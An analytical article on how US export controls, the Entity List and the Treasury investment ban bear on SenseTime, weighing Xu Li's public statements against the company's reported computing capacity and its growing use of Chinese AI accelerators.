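# Xu Li on US chip export controls and China's access to AI compute

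## Xu Li, SenseTime and the US restrictions

Xu Li is a Chinese computer scientist who co-founded the artificial intelligence company SenseTime in 2014 and is its executive chairman and chief executive. He received his doctorate from the Chinese University of Hong Kong in 2010, working on computer vision and computational imaging, and was a research scientist at Lenovo before joining SenseTime, according to the company's *Corporate Governance* page. SenseTime became known for face recognition and grew into China's largest seller of computer-vision applications. In its results announcement of March 2026, the company described a strategy linking computing infrastructure, large models, and applications of those models. SenseTime uses the infrastructure, called SenseCore, to train its own models and also rents it to customers, so a shortage of chips can hurt both its model development and its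 rental business.

Three US measures affect SenseTime. They come from two departments, name different companies and forbid different things, though press accounts often group them together as "sanctions".

### The Entity List and the investment ban

On 9 October 2019 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added 28 Chinese organisations to the Entity List, a list of buyers who need a licence to receive controlled US goods. BIS said they had played a part in the repression and high-technology surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. For most goods, it would refuse a licence by default. *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2019) lists SenseTime as "Sense Time", with an address in a Beijing science park. In an unsigned statement, SenseTime (2019) said it was "deeply disappointed".

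In 2020, BIS revised the entry to add the name of one subsidiary, Beijing Sensetime Technology Development Co., Ltd., and make "SenseTime" an alias, as Bloomberg's *Blacklisted China AI Firm Says Just One Unit Subject to Sanction* reported. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2020) shows that the entry was listed under the Beijing company's name by July of that year. When SenseTime applied to list its shares in Hong Kong in August 2021, its prospectus cited an opinion from the law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed that the restrictions applied only to the Beijing subsidiary, not to other companies in the group.

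Axios' *Scoop* (2021) supports the legal premise of SenseTime's narrow reading, that Entity List restrictions apply to the companies BIS names and not to their parents or sister firms. A Commerce spokesperson also referred to "Beijing SenseTime's placement" on the list when speaking to Axios, which fits that reading but doesn't confirm it. According to Bloomberg, however, the 2020 wording appeared to cover more of the company, and Bloomberg could not establish that Commerce had intended SenseTime's interpretation. The Beijing subsidiary was also a significant part of the business, owning 68 of the 100 patents described in the prospectus as material. If the lawyers were right, a SenseTime company in Shanghai could still buy an Nvidia chip in 2021 on the same terms as most other Chinese firms. SenseTime told investors in the prospectus that the listing had caused no material adverse impact.

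The Treasury imposed the investment ban on 10 December 2021. It forbids US persons to buy or sell the publicly traded securities of SenseTime Group Limited, but does not restrict which chips the company may buy. In *Treasury Sanctions Perpetrators of Serious Human Rights Abuse*, the Treasury said it acted because the company wholly owned a Shenzhen subsidiary that had developed face-recognition programs able to determine ethnicity, with a particular focus on Uyghurs. SenseTime rejected the accusation. The ban came on the day SenseTime was due to price its shares and delayed the listing by a few weeks.

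### What the chip rules measure

The third measure, the chip export controls, covers exports to China as a whole, not just exports to named organizations.

An accelerator is a chip built for the parallel arithmetic of AI, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Huawei Ascend. Training creates a model by adjusting its internal numbers as many accelerators process a large amount of data together. The accelerators constantly exchange results, so the speed of the links between them matters as well as the speed of each chip. Inference runs the finished model for users and often needs far fewer chips per request.

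SenseTime reports its computing capacity in petaFLOPS, or quadrillions of arithmetic operations per second. Nvidia rates its A100, the standard training chip of the early 2020s, at 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or about 0.31 petaFLOPS. At that rate, a thousand petaFLOPS would be about 3,200 A100s. The A100 does twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so a petaFLOPS total can't be converted into a number of chips unless the precision is known.

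### The chip rules from 2022 to late 2026

BIS issued the first rule on 7 October 2022. It required a licence for a chip only if both its processing speed and the bandwidth of its links to other chips exceeded set limits. The rule blocked Nvidia's A100 and its faster successor, the H100. Nvidia responded with versions for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, with the same peak processing speed but slower links. Both fell just outside the rule, so Chinese companies could buy them for another year.

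The second rule, of 17 October 2023, closed that gap. As Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Comprehensive Upgrade of Its Controls on Semiconductor Exports to China* (2023) explains, BIS dropped the test of link bandwidth altogether. In its place came total processing performance, or TPP, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A second figure, performance density, divides TPP by the area of the chip in square millimetres, and BIS added it so that buyers could not assemble the same power from many smaller chips. 段, 蒋 and colleagues (2025), in *AI 管制前沿*, a guide from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, give the combinations that in principle require a licence:

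| Total processing performance | Performance density |
|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

The A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, and multiplying 312 by 16 gives a TPP of 4,992, a little over the top threshold. The A800 has the same TPP because only its links were slower. The H100 and H800 score more than three times as high.

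The 2023 rule also applied to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Until then, a foreign subsidiary could buy advanced chips, install them in a third country and give its Chinese parent access. BIS now required a licence to sell such chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the buyer is located. For SenseTime, this made the old argument about which subsidiary was on the Entity List much less useful, at least for advanced accelerators. On the same day, BIS added two Chinese chip designers, Biren and Moore Threads, to the Entity List, with an extra restriction that made it harder for them to have chips manufactured overseas.

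In late 2023 Nvidia redesigned its chips for China again and developed the H20, which has a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9, just outside every row of the table. It was much weaker than the H100 at training but still useful for inference. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence for an "indefinite" period, this time because of its bandwidth. Sales later resumed in part. A buyer could thus order a chip that complied with every published threshold and still lose access to it. Geopolitical Monitor makes this point in arguing that the controls have made US technology an unreliable base for Chinese AI firms.

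On 13 January 2026 BIS eased its restrictions on Nvidia's H200, a more capable chip than the H20, and on comparable products such as AMD's MI325X. Instead of presuming refusal, it would judge applications case by case, on conditions that included security procedures at the buyer and independent testing. The United States also imposed a 25 per cent tariff on the chips as they passed through the country to China. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). SenseTime is not among the three buyers the report names.

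By then Beijing had become an obstacle too. It wanted Chinese companies to depend less on US technology, and it allowed H200s in only under its own import licences. The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August 2026, and most of each company's US-approved allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). In November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment, while several large internet companies had received roughly 10,000 each. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of this generation to China, and gave no reason. Either government may therefore have caused a Chinese firm's shortage of Nvidia chips in late 2026, and an executive who mentioned "restrictions" was not necessarily referring to Washington's.

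The remaining route for Chinese companies was to rent computing power from overseas data centres. Under earlier BIS advice, this generally fell outside the export rules if the company received no controlled hardware or software. BIS narrowed this route with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule was meant to stop companies from getting round the existing limits through data centres in third countries. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China.

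Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as an aggregate TPP of 12 million, at one site or across linked sites. That equals 750 petaFLOPS at 16 bits, or about 760 H100s, which is a small cluster for large-model training. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above that level have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS also extended licence requirements for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion, but exempted qualifying US-owned buyers.

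None of these rules required Chinese owners to stop using chips they had lawfully imported before the rules took effect, so purchase dates matter a great deal in judging SenseTime's statements about its supply.

### Xu's position before the chip rules

In July 2022, three months before the first chip rule, Xu gave his view of the US measures in an interview published by the South China Morning Post as *SenseTime defied US sanction to raise capital in Hong Kong*. He regretted that SenseTime was "caught in the middle of geopolitical tension", and said technology should be a "global goal" for all of humanity. His regret repeated the company's line almost word for word. In December 2021 SenseTime had said it regretted being "caught in the middle of geopolitical disputes", according to Fortune.

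He was more specific about the share listing. SenseTime had gone ahead with it three weeks after the investment ban, without US investors. Xu said that withdrawing would have prevented other sanctioned technology companies from raising money the same way and damaged Hong Kong's standing as a place to raise it. His argument was about access to capital, and the investment ban was the measure hurting the company at the time.

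Xu did not mention chips as a constraint in the published interview. He did discuss infrastructure, including a new US$800 million data centre in Shanghai. He said the system needed two years of investment, that SenseTime had already spent heavily, and that "future investment costs will be smaller". He made this forecast while Chinese companies could still buy A100s. The interview is good evidence of how he liked to frame the dispute with Washington, but it predates the chip export controls.

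### Who speaks for SenseTime

Xu's later public remarks come from chairman's statements in annual reports, results calls with analysts, product launches and press interviews. These sources are not equally good evidence of what he thinks.

The chairman's statement is safer to treat as the company's position, which Xu endorses, than as a personal remark. The one in SenseTime's *Annual Report 2022* opens with the same sentences as the business review in the results announcement that SenseTime issued in March 2023. Calls and interviews are closer to his own words, particularly when he answers a question he did not choose, but editors select from them, translators rephrase them, and transcription software makes mistakes. One machine-made call transcript turns NEO, the name of a SenseTime model architecture, into "Leo". Claims made at launches need checking against another source because launches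 are sales events.

A headline that credits "SenseTime's Xu" may mean Xu Li or Xu Bing, another co-founder. Xu Bing had standing to speak, as SenseTime's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) lists him as one of its two authorised representatives, the company's formal contacts with the stock exchange. He does not appear on the company's current list of directors. Yang Fan, also a co-founder, is a director and president of the SenseCore business, so he often knows more than anyone else about the company's chips. He also chairs an industry alliance that promotes the use of AI chips, which gives him an interest in their success. Readers may also mistake the words of Lewis Fung, a colleague who is not on the board, for the company's settled view or for Xu Li's. A statement by any of these three is evidence about SenseTime, but it is evidence about Xu Li only if he repeats it.

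Filings are the most reliable source for figures because directors are accountable for them. SenseTime's environmental and social report for 2025, for example, includes an undertaking by all directors that it contains no false records, misleading statements or material omissions. But a filing can give an accurate total for computing capacity and still omit what outsiders most want to know, such as a breakdown by chip model, supplier or date of purchase.

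Xu has strong reasons to prefer the total. SenseTime's adjusted net loss more than tripled to 4.7 billion yuan in 2022, so it needs investors to believe that it can keep building. He held 3.8 per cent of the shares at the listing, so his own wealth also depends on their confidence. Customers who rent SenseCore want to hear that supply is secure. Beijing wants to hear about Chinese chips, and SenseTime has news to give it. *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that more than ten Chinese chipmakers had adapted their products to SenseTime's newest model by launch day in November 2026. The company's own announcements lean towards good news of this kind. In March 2025 it told shareholders that its SenseNova model had been the first in China to surpass OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and listed its top places in Chinese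 rankings.

An executive who spoke candidly about American chips would gain little and take some risk. The US Commerce Department told Axios in 2021 that it continually reviews whether companies are receiving controlled items when it decides whom to add to the Entity List. If an executive publicly described how his group obtained its Nvidia accelerators, he would be giving the department information for that review.

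## The chips SenseTime held and added

The rules let companies keep using chips they had lawfully imported, so several Chinese executives could reassure investors by claiming to have stockpiled chips ahead of a rule. Xu Li instead reported the capacity SenseTime already had running.

### What Xu said after each rule

On 28 March 2023, SenseTime published its first annual results since the October 2022 rule. The press release quoted Xu as saying that the company had always been "forward-looking" and was "actively investing in the construction of high-performance computing infrastructure" (SenseTime, 2023). He mentioned neither export controls nor a stockpile. In his chairman's statement for the same year, he offered customers "a plentiful supply of computational power".

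Hong Kong law requires a listed company to describe its principal risks. SenseTime referred shareholders to the chairman's statement and the management discussion for that description. The management discussion covers exposure to exchange rates and interest rates, among other things. Xu's statement does not mention export controls, although the United States had blocked exports of the A100 to China less than six months earlier.

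Xu Bing also took part in the results call that day. A machine-made transcript of SenseTime's call (2023) introduces both men as "Shubi", so only their titles distinguish them.

Xu's next annual statement came after the second rule, of October 2023. In SenseTime's *Annual Report 2023* he described "breakthrough growth" in computing power, to 12,000 petaFLOPS, with 45,000 GPUs "under operation", and said the company expected to extend its network to more places in 2024. He again reported computing capacity, not a stockpile of chips. He used the phrase "rich reserve" about processing multimodal data.

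Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, was much more direct in November 2023. According to DIGITIMES, Lau said that Tencent was "among the Chinese companies with the largest stockpiles of AI chips", had been the first to order Nvidia's H800, and had enough chips to develop its Hunyuan model for "at least a few more generations". He said Tencent would keep its best chips for training, use weaker ones for inference, and look for Chinese inference chips. Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the start-up 01.AI, also claimed a reserve that month. The South China Morning Post's *Tech war* reported that in 2022 the carmaker Xpeng said it had years of supply.

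Lau was vague about quantity but said Tencent expected to train several more models without buying another Nvidia chip. A capacity figure includes no such forecast. Lau also conceded that the controls would hurt Tencent's cloud business, which rents computing power to others, and SenseTime depends on the same kind of business. Stored chips earn no rent, so a loss-making company with customers waiting has good reason to use them.

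SenseTime may still have bought chips in advance. Its capital spending rose from 1,266 million yuan in 2021 to 5,167 million in 2022, according to SenseTime's *2022全年业绩简报* (2023), the slides for the March 2023 call. But that total includes buildings, land-use rights and intangible assets as well as servers, and SenseTime opened a large data centre the same year. In 2023 capital spending fell by 20 per cent, excluding a one-time investment in an office building, while the number of GPUs rose by two-thirds. SenseTime could have paid for GPUs in 2022 and put them into service in 2023. Other organisations could equally have paid for some of the new GPUs.

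### Lingang and the reported series

The data centre was in Lingang, a development zone in Shanghai. Verdict reported that it cost $880 million, covered 130,000 square metres and had room for 5,000 computer racks. It added to SenseTime's 23 existing computing clusters. Xu called the launch "a major milestone" in building AI infrastructure.

SenseTime designed Lingang for 3,740 petaFLOPS, about three-quarters of the 5,000 petaFLOPS it reported for the whole group in March 2023. The design figure is for a full building, and SenseTime may not yet have filled it.

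The table gives the capacity SenseTime has reported since then. The last column gives the average capacity per GPU in teraFLOPS, or thousandths of a petaFLOPS.

| Reported in | Capacity (petaFLOPS) | GPUs | Average per GPU (teraFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 5,000 | 27,000 | 185 |
| August 2023 | 6,000 | about 30,000 | 200 |
| 2023 annual results | 12,000 | 45,000 | 267 |
| 2024 annual results | over 23,000 | – | – |
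| March 2026 | about 40,400 | – | – |

Reported capacity thus grew eightfold in three years. If SenseTime counts operations on 16-bit numbers, the latest total equals about 41,000 H100s.

### Why the average GPU became faster

The March 2023 average of 185 teraFLOPS per GPU is well below an A100's 312 at 16 bits, which implies that many of the chips were older or weaker. About 16,000 A100s would have supplied 5,000 petaFLOPS, so at least 11,000 of SenseTime's 27,000 GPUs were slower than an A100 on that measure.

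The chips added later look quite different. Between August 2023 and the annual results, SenseTime added 15,000 GPUs and 6,000 petaFLOPS, an average of 400 teraFLOPS per added GPU. These are round numbers, and if each of the four totals behind them is correct only to the nearest thousand, the average could be anywhere from about 312 to 500 teraFLOPS. Even at the bottom of that range, the average GPU added while the United States was tightening its rules would match an A100.

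Newer Nvidia chips are the simplest explanation for the reported increase. The A800 has the A100's processing speed and the H800 runs at about 990 teraFLOPS, so 13,000 A800s and 2,000 H800s would produce almost exactly that increase. Such a purchase could have been legal. Gregory Allen testified to the US Congress that "an enormous number" of these chips went to China in the year before the October 2023 rule, when Nvidia's disclosed sales to the country exceeded $9 billion. Chinese companies also rushed to buy before the rule took effect, according to DIGITIMES. However, CSIS's *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls* mentions an accusation that SenseTime used intermediaries to buy banned AI components. The capacity figures neither support nor weaken this accusation, because a chip adds the same number of petaFLOPS however it was bought.

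But SenseTime could also have reached an average of 400 without any H800s, by adding only A100-class chips and counting 28 per cent of them at the doubled 8-bit rate.

Retiring old GPUs could have had a similar effect, since the reported increase is a net figure. Suppose SenseTime scrapped 6,200 GPUs of 100 teraFLOPS each. It would then have needed about 21,200 new ones to reach 45,000, and these would have averaged 312 teraFLOPS, the same as an A100. Chinese accelerators also contributed to the total. In March 2023 SenseTime already had a cluster of them with more than 500 petaFLOPS.

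The filings don't show which of these explanations is correct, because their totals have no stated precision or breakdown by chip model. They do show that SenseTime added capacity throughout 2023, with chips that were on average faster than its old ones, so it wasn't merely keeping its pre-2022 machines running.

### Owned and managed capacity

SenseTime also changed how it described the total. In its March 2023 slides, it called the 5,000 petaFLOPS 自有算力 ("own computing power"). A year later, Xu wrote of a "computing power network managed by us", with new nodes in Shanghai, Shenzhen, Guangzhou, Fuzhou, Jinan and Chongqing. A company can manage a data centre that a local government or a telecoms operator has paid for. If SenseTime included such centres, some of the growth from 5,000 to 12,000 petaFLOPS came from a wider definition rather than its own purchases.

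SenseTime's 2022 accounts are consistent with the description of that year's capacity as its own. Its cost of sales included only 13.8 million yuan for server operation and cloud services, compared with capital spending of more than 5 billion yuan. This is a partial check, since computing power rented for research would appear under research expenses instead. For later years, a large rise in rental or service fees alongside flat capital spending would suggest managed capacity. The fall in capital spending in 2023 is slight evidence of this, but it covers only one year, and payments often come well before or after a machine starts work.

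Who owns the chips matters less to a customer who needs a model trained next month than to an investor. A centre that SenseTime manages for another owner can be busy and profitable, but that owner may decide who uses it, and SenseTime can't necessarily switch the chips to its own models when supplies run short.

### How much could train one model

A useful test of these totals is how long the chips would take to train a model with 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. SenseTime's 5,000 petaFLOPS amount to 5 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second at full speed, but chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data. If they achieved 40 per cent of full speed, or 2 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, the run would take 5 million seconds, about 58 days.

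This assumes that every GPU could work on the same job, which was far from true. In SenseTime's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2022*, the largest single training task used up to 4,000 GPUs. The same run would take about 390 days on 4,000 GPUs of average speed, or about 230 days on 4,000 A100s.

SenseTime also claimed that it could train 20 large models at once, but its English and Chinese accounts differ on how many chips this would take. In the English announcement, each model uses "thousands of GPUs", which would require at least 40,000 in all, well above the 27,000 SenseTime had. In the Chinese slides, each model uses a thousand chips, or 20,000 in all, which is possible. But eight customers were already using 7,000 GPUs to train their own models, so the 20 models would have needed all the rest.

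According to SenseTime's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2023*, by August 2023 the company was using about 10,000 GPUs, a third of its total, for language-model research with Chinese research institutions, and about 2,000 more for an image generator. One product of that research, InternLM, had 104 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on 1.6 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. Training it would have taken about 10<sup>24</sup> operations, using the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. At 40 per cent utilisation, 4,000 A100s could do that in a little over three weeks. SenseTime therefore had enough connected chips for the model it released that June, but a model needing ten times the computation would have occupied its largest cluster for most of a year.

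SenseTime's position had improved by the time of its 2023 annual results, when it reported connecting up to 10,000 GPUs. At that year's average speed, they could complete 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about 109 days. SenseTime also reported an "acceleration efficiency" of 90 per cent for them. This term normally means the share of their speed that chips keep when they work together, while the assumed 40 per cent compares actual work with the chips' rated maximum, so the two figures do not conflict. The company said its systems could train for more than 30 days without interruption and recover from a fault within half an hour, so breakdowns need not have added much to the 109 days.

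Connecting 10,000 GPUs helped frontier training more than doubling total capacity did, because the new total was spread over several cities. SenseTime had introduced unified scheduling across its network, which lets it send each job to a centre with room. That is very useful for a rental business, but it doesn't make chips in Fuzhou and Chongqing work as one cluster, because training depends on fast links between chips.

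### The Financial Times warning

In October 2023 the Financial Times reported that the chip controls threatened SenseTime's plan to earn money by renting out computing power. Biometric Update's *Growth stymied on all sides of biometric surveillance firm SenseTime* summarised the article. SenseTime badly needed the new business because its smart-city revenue, which came largely from surveillance, had fallen by 58 per cent in the first half of the year. Its market value had dropped from $16.5 billion when it listed to $5.9 billion.

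ChannelNews' *Is China's AI Company, SenseTime, Dead In The Water?* gave the same market values in a fuller account. It quoted an unnamed AI investor who called the new rule "the end of the road for the data centre" and said that SenseTime could never buy another Nvidia chip. The investor argued that more GPUs meant better models and mattered more than hiring people with doctorates. SenseTime replied, "We take a proactive approach to secure our supply chain". That statement, which was not attributed to Xu, is the closest the company came to claiming a reserve.

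The investor's remark was wrong as a forecast about the data-centre business. Capacity had doubled from its August level by the time of the annual results and nearly doubled again by the end of 2024. Revenue from generative AI, which includes renting out infrastructure to train and run models, tripled in 2023 to 1,184 million yuan. Some of that growth came before October, but a business that was finished would not have reached 40,400 petaFLOPS in 2026, even if other organisations owned part of the equipment.

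The remark about Nvidia is harder to judge. SenseTime could have met the 2023 increase with chips it had bought before the rule. "Never" was too strong as a matter of law, because Nvidia soon designed the H20 to fall outside the new limits. SenseTime's capacity totals don't show whether it bought any H20s, because chips from other suppliers would also have raised them. In October 2024, Gao and Chen reported in *SenseTime's AI data center heavily utilizes Chinese chips including Huawei, Biren* that SenseTime had announced its Shanghai data centre would make extensive use of Chinese-made chips.

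## Reliance on Chinese accelerators

SenseTime was running some Chinese accelerators before its October 2024 announcement about the Shanghai data centre. On the March 2026 results call, Xu Li explained the role he saw for such chips.

### Xu's position

In a machine-made transcript of SenseTime's call, Xu promises to take domestic computing power from "merely usable" to "highly efficient". The slides, SenseTime's *2025 Annual Results Presentation* (2026), use "usable" and "user friendly", and his chairman's statement in SenseTime's *Annual Report 2025* uses "Available" and "Effective". All three pairs probably translate 可用 and 好用, roughly "can be used" and "good to use". If so, Xu was admitting that Chinese chips had been awkward to work with, and "highly efficient" is more precise than what he promised.

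Later in the call he said that "different parts of the inference process may involve different chips", which gives the best performance for the money. He called this a significant area of growth. Asked about a cluster of Chinese chips that SenseTime had opened in the Middle East, he said such investments "promote the influence of China's domestic ecosystem", let SenseTime cut costs by tuning its software with Chinese suppliers, and made overseas customers more likely to stay.

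These reasons are commercial, and Xu did not mention export controls on the call. He came closest to doing so in his chairman's statement, which uses the phrase "chip process constraints", a reference to the less advanced manufacturing available to Chinese chip designers.

### The Chinese share of SenseTime's capacity

Helen Fang, an analyst at HSBC, asked on the same call what percentage of the chips in SenseTime's own operations and external services were Chinese. Yang Fan, who runs the infrastructure business, answered that Chinese chips supplied more than 5,500 of the group's 40,400 petaFLOPS, or about 14 per cent. He did not separate SenseTime's own use from its customers'. The slides and the annual report confirm the total but don't give the Chinese portion, so the transcript is the only source for the 5,500 figure.

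The annual report specifies that the total is for 16-bit numbers, so the other 34,900 petaFLOPS equal about 35,000 H100s, or 112,000 A100s. Yang Fan did not identify those chips, but most are probably Nvidia's. The Chinese chip designer Enflame put Nvidia's share of China's accelerator market in 2024 at about 70 per cent in a filing for its share listing, *上海燧原科技股份有限公司首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市申请文件的审核问询函之回复报告* (2026).

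Yang Fan said that the share of SenseTime's computing power supplied by Chinese chips was certain to rise. It had risen slowly until then. In March 2023 a cluster of Chinese chips supplied more than 500 of SenseTime's 5,000 petaFLOPS, or at least 10 per cent. Over the next three years SenseTime added about 35,400 petaFLOPS, of which Chinese chips supplied at most 5,000.

SenseTime's most recent growth is the hardest to explain. According to Zhang (2025), it had 25,000 petaFLOPS in August 2025, so it added 15,400 in about seven months. Even if every Chinese accelerator it had in March 2026 had arrived in those months, other chips would still have supplied about 9,900 petaFLOPS of the increase, equivalent to 10,000 H100s or 67,000 of the weaker H20s. The US was restricting both chips at the time. Some of this capacity may belong to other organisations. SenseTime's data-centre operating costs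 rose from 125 million yuan in 2024 to 329 million in 2025, as one would expect if it was running more centres for others, but its capital spending also tripled, to 3,488 million yuan. The accounts are consistent with SenseTime buying some of the capacity and managing some for others, but they don't show who sold the chips.

By August 2026 SenseTime's total computing capacity had reached 48,000 petaFLOPS. The business review in its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) doesn't give the share from Chinese accelerators. If all the capacity added since March came from Chinese accelerators and SenseTime retired nothing, that share would have been about 27 per cent.

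### Why changing chips is hard

An AI model's code breaks its work into standard operations, called operators, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Each operator needs a small program written for the chip that will run it. Nvidia and its users have spent nearly two decades writing and tuning such programs in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, but CUDA programs don't run on a Huawei Ascend. Engineers who move a model to Ascend must find or write a replacement for each program the model uses. They must also check the results, because small differences in rounding can accumulate over a long training run and spoil the model. A replacement that works but is poorly tuned leaves the chip idle much of the time.

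Much of this work has to be repeated for each Chinese supplier. Chen reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, considers the chips' designs and software relatively closed and the cost of switching between chips high.

Memory is another obstacle. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, more than most single accelerators hold, so engineers have to divide it among several. The links between them are critical because the chips must combine their corrections to the model before each new training step, and one slow chip delays all the others. In an interview for *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代* (Yang, 2026), Dong Longfei, an executive at the chipmaker Moore Threads, compared 256 chips to an orchestra of 256 good players who still have to learn to play together.

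Failures become more frequent as a cluster grows. If each accelerator failed once in five years on average, a cluster of 10,000 would have more than five failures a day. Each failure could stop the training run until engineers restarted it from the last saved copy. Buyers have less experience with how Chinese chips fail in clusters of that size, which is one reason SenseTime can sell the service of operating them.

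### Adapting and mixing chips

More than ten Chinese chipmakers supported SenseTime's SenseNova Loop-9B model at its launch in November 2026. The platforms included Huawei's Ascend, Cambricon, Hygon, Biren, Moore Threads, MetaX and Kunlunxin. For this "Day 0" support, chipmakers prepare their operators, memory use and methods of dividing the work before the model comes out, so customers can start testing it sooner. SenseTime had arranged similar support for its U1 model in April.

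This is good evidence that Chinese chips can run SenseTime's smaller models. The name Loop-9B suggests 9 billion parameters, which at 16 bits each would take up 18 gigabytes and fit on a single modern accelerator, so running the model would avoid most of the problems of linking chips together. But same-day support is not evidence that any of these chips trained the model. Chen quotes the technology analyst Chen Jing as saying that the current wave of adaptation helps with inference, while training very large models needs much more computing capacity, memory and communication between processors.

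SenseTime has also trained models on several kinds of chip at once. Its software has to give each kind work in proportion to its speed. For example, if two chips split a model's 60 layers evenly and one is twice as fast as the other, the faster chip spends half its time waiting. If the faster chip takes 40 layers and the slower one takes 20, they finish together.

In March 2025 SenseTime said that it could run one training job on 5,000 mixed chips at 95 per cent of the efficiency of a cluster with a single type of chip, according to Laoyaoba (2025). A year later the company reported training and inference on 10,000 mixed chips. The 95 per cent measures only the efficiency lost by mixing chips, so a slow cluster could score as high as a fast one. In August 2026 SenseTime said it could raise the share of a Chinese chip's theoretical speed that a model uses to as much as 2.5 times the manufacturer's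 baseline, but it did not give the baseline, so this claim doesn't show how well the chips perform either. An increase from 10 to 25 per cent would be useful but the share would still be poor, whereas an increase from 20 to 50 per cent would be very good.

Xu's point about using different chips for inference has a sounder technical basis. A language model first reads the user's whole prompt, a stage called prefill, and then writes its answer one token at a time, which is called decoding. For a model with 10 billion parameters and a prompt of 10,000 tokens, prefill takes about 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations, or 0.64 seconds on an A100 at full speed, and the chip can process the tokens together. In decoding, the chip has to read all 20 gigabytes of parameters from memory for each new token. An A100 takes about 10 milliseconds to read them and less than 0.1 milliseconds to do the arithmetic.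 A chip serving many users at once can use each read for all of them, but decoding still depends much more on memory speed than prefill does.

An operator can therefore use chips with fast arithmetic for prefill and chips with fast memory for decoding, if the link between them can carry the intermediate results. In the transcript, Xu refers to "information separation", which is probably a mishearing of the term for this technique. SenseTime's interim announcement lists prefill/decode separation among the methods the company uses on Chinese chips, so Xu was describing its own practice as well as an industry trend.

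### Which chips train SenseTime's models

SenseTime promotes Chinese chips, but its interim announcement distinguishes "domestic" from "advanced" compute. The company says it takes advantage of the links and memory of "advanced compute" to train models that handle very long inputs. It uses both kinds in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model produces many trial answers and learns from their scores. The domestic chips help produce the answers, which is inference, while a separate part of the system adjusts the model. SenseTime appears to keep its better chips for the most demanding training, much as Martin Lau said Tencent would.

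The main exception is Kairos, a model that simulates the physical world for robots. SenseTime's annual report says it was trained entirely on Chinese clusters, but the version SenseTime tested against competitors has only 4 billion parameters. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) estimates that a centre with hundreds of petaFLOPS is enough to train or adapt models of up to about 10 billion parameters, while training a large general-purpose model from scratch needs a cluster of 10,000 high-end chips. Kairos shows that SenseTime can complete a training run without Nvidia chips, at a size where problems with links and faults are still manageable.

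It is unclear from the call whether SenseTime's customers use its Chinese chips mainly for training or for inference. When an analyst asked whether demand for the chips came mainly from training, Yang Fan, according to the transcript, replied that their use for inference was "very widespread", then that demand was still mostly for training. The answer refers to Yang Fan in the third person, so someone else may have given part of it.

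### Clusters and suppliers

Lewis Fung of SenseTime spoke of diversifying suppliers in May 2024, well before Xu's remarks. By March 2026 the company was working with more than a dozen Chinese chipmakers and selling access to their products through an online marketplace. It said it was the first in the industry to integrate a liquid-cooled cluster of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, and that it had adapted its software to Huawei's system of 384 linked Ascends. It also has ties to Sunrise, a chip designer it spun off. SenseTime's annual report lists inference GPUs among the businesses it has incubated, so the company has a financial interest in Chinese chips as well as a need for them.

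Customers have also pushed SenseTime towards Chinese chips. Yang Fan said that demand for these chips first came from government bodies, state-owned companies and research institutes that specifically wanted them, and that internet companies and start-ups had become more open to them only in recent months. Individual customers that once needed hundreds of petaFLOPS were now asking for thousands. Some of SenseTime's 5,500 petaFLOPS may therefore exist because customers required Chinese chips, regardless of what SenseTime would have chosen for its own models.

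The overseas cluster Xu described is in Saudi Arabia. SenseTime worked with local partners and calls the project "asset-light", meaning it mainly supplies software and expertise and invests less capital. The project supports his claim that Chinese hardware can be exported, but SenseTime has not published the cluster's size or the names of its chip suppliers.

Its plan for Hong Kong is much larger. On 16 June 2026 SenseTime signed a memorandum of understanding with the Hong Kong Science and Technology Parks Corporation, according to Gasgoo's *Construction Launches on Hong Kong's Largest Domestic Intelligent Computing Center* (2026). The partners aim to reach 40,000 petaFLOPS of Chinese computing power by 2030, more than seven times what SenseTime had in March. Huawei's newest system, shown in Shanghai in July, links 1,024 Ascend 950 chips and performs about 1,000 petaFLOPS on 8-bit numbers.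 The Hong Kong centre would need about 40 of these systems if its target is for 8-bit numbers, or about 80 (roughly 82,000 chips) if the target is for 16-bit numbers and the chips run at half speed on them.

### The quality and supply of Chinese chips

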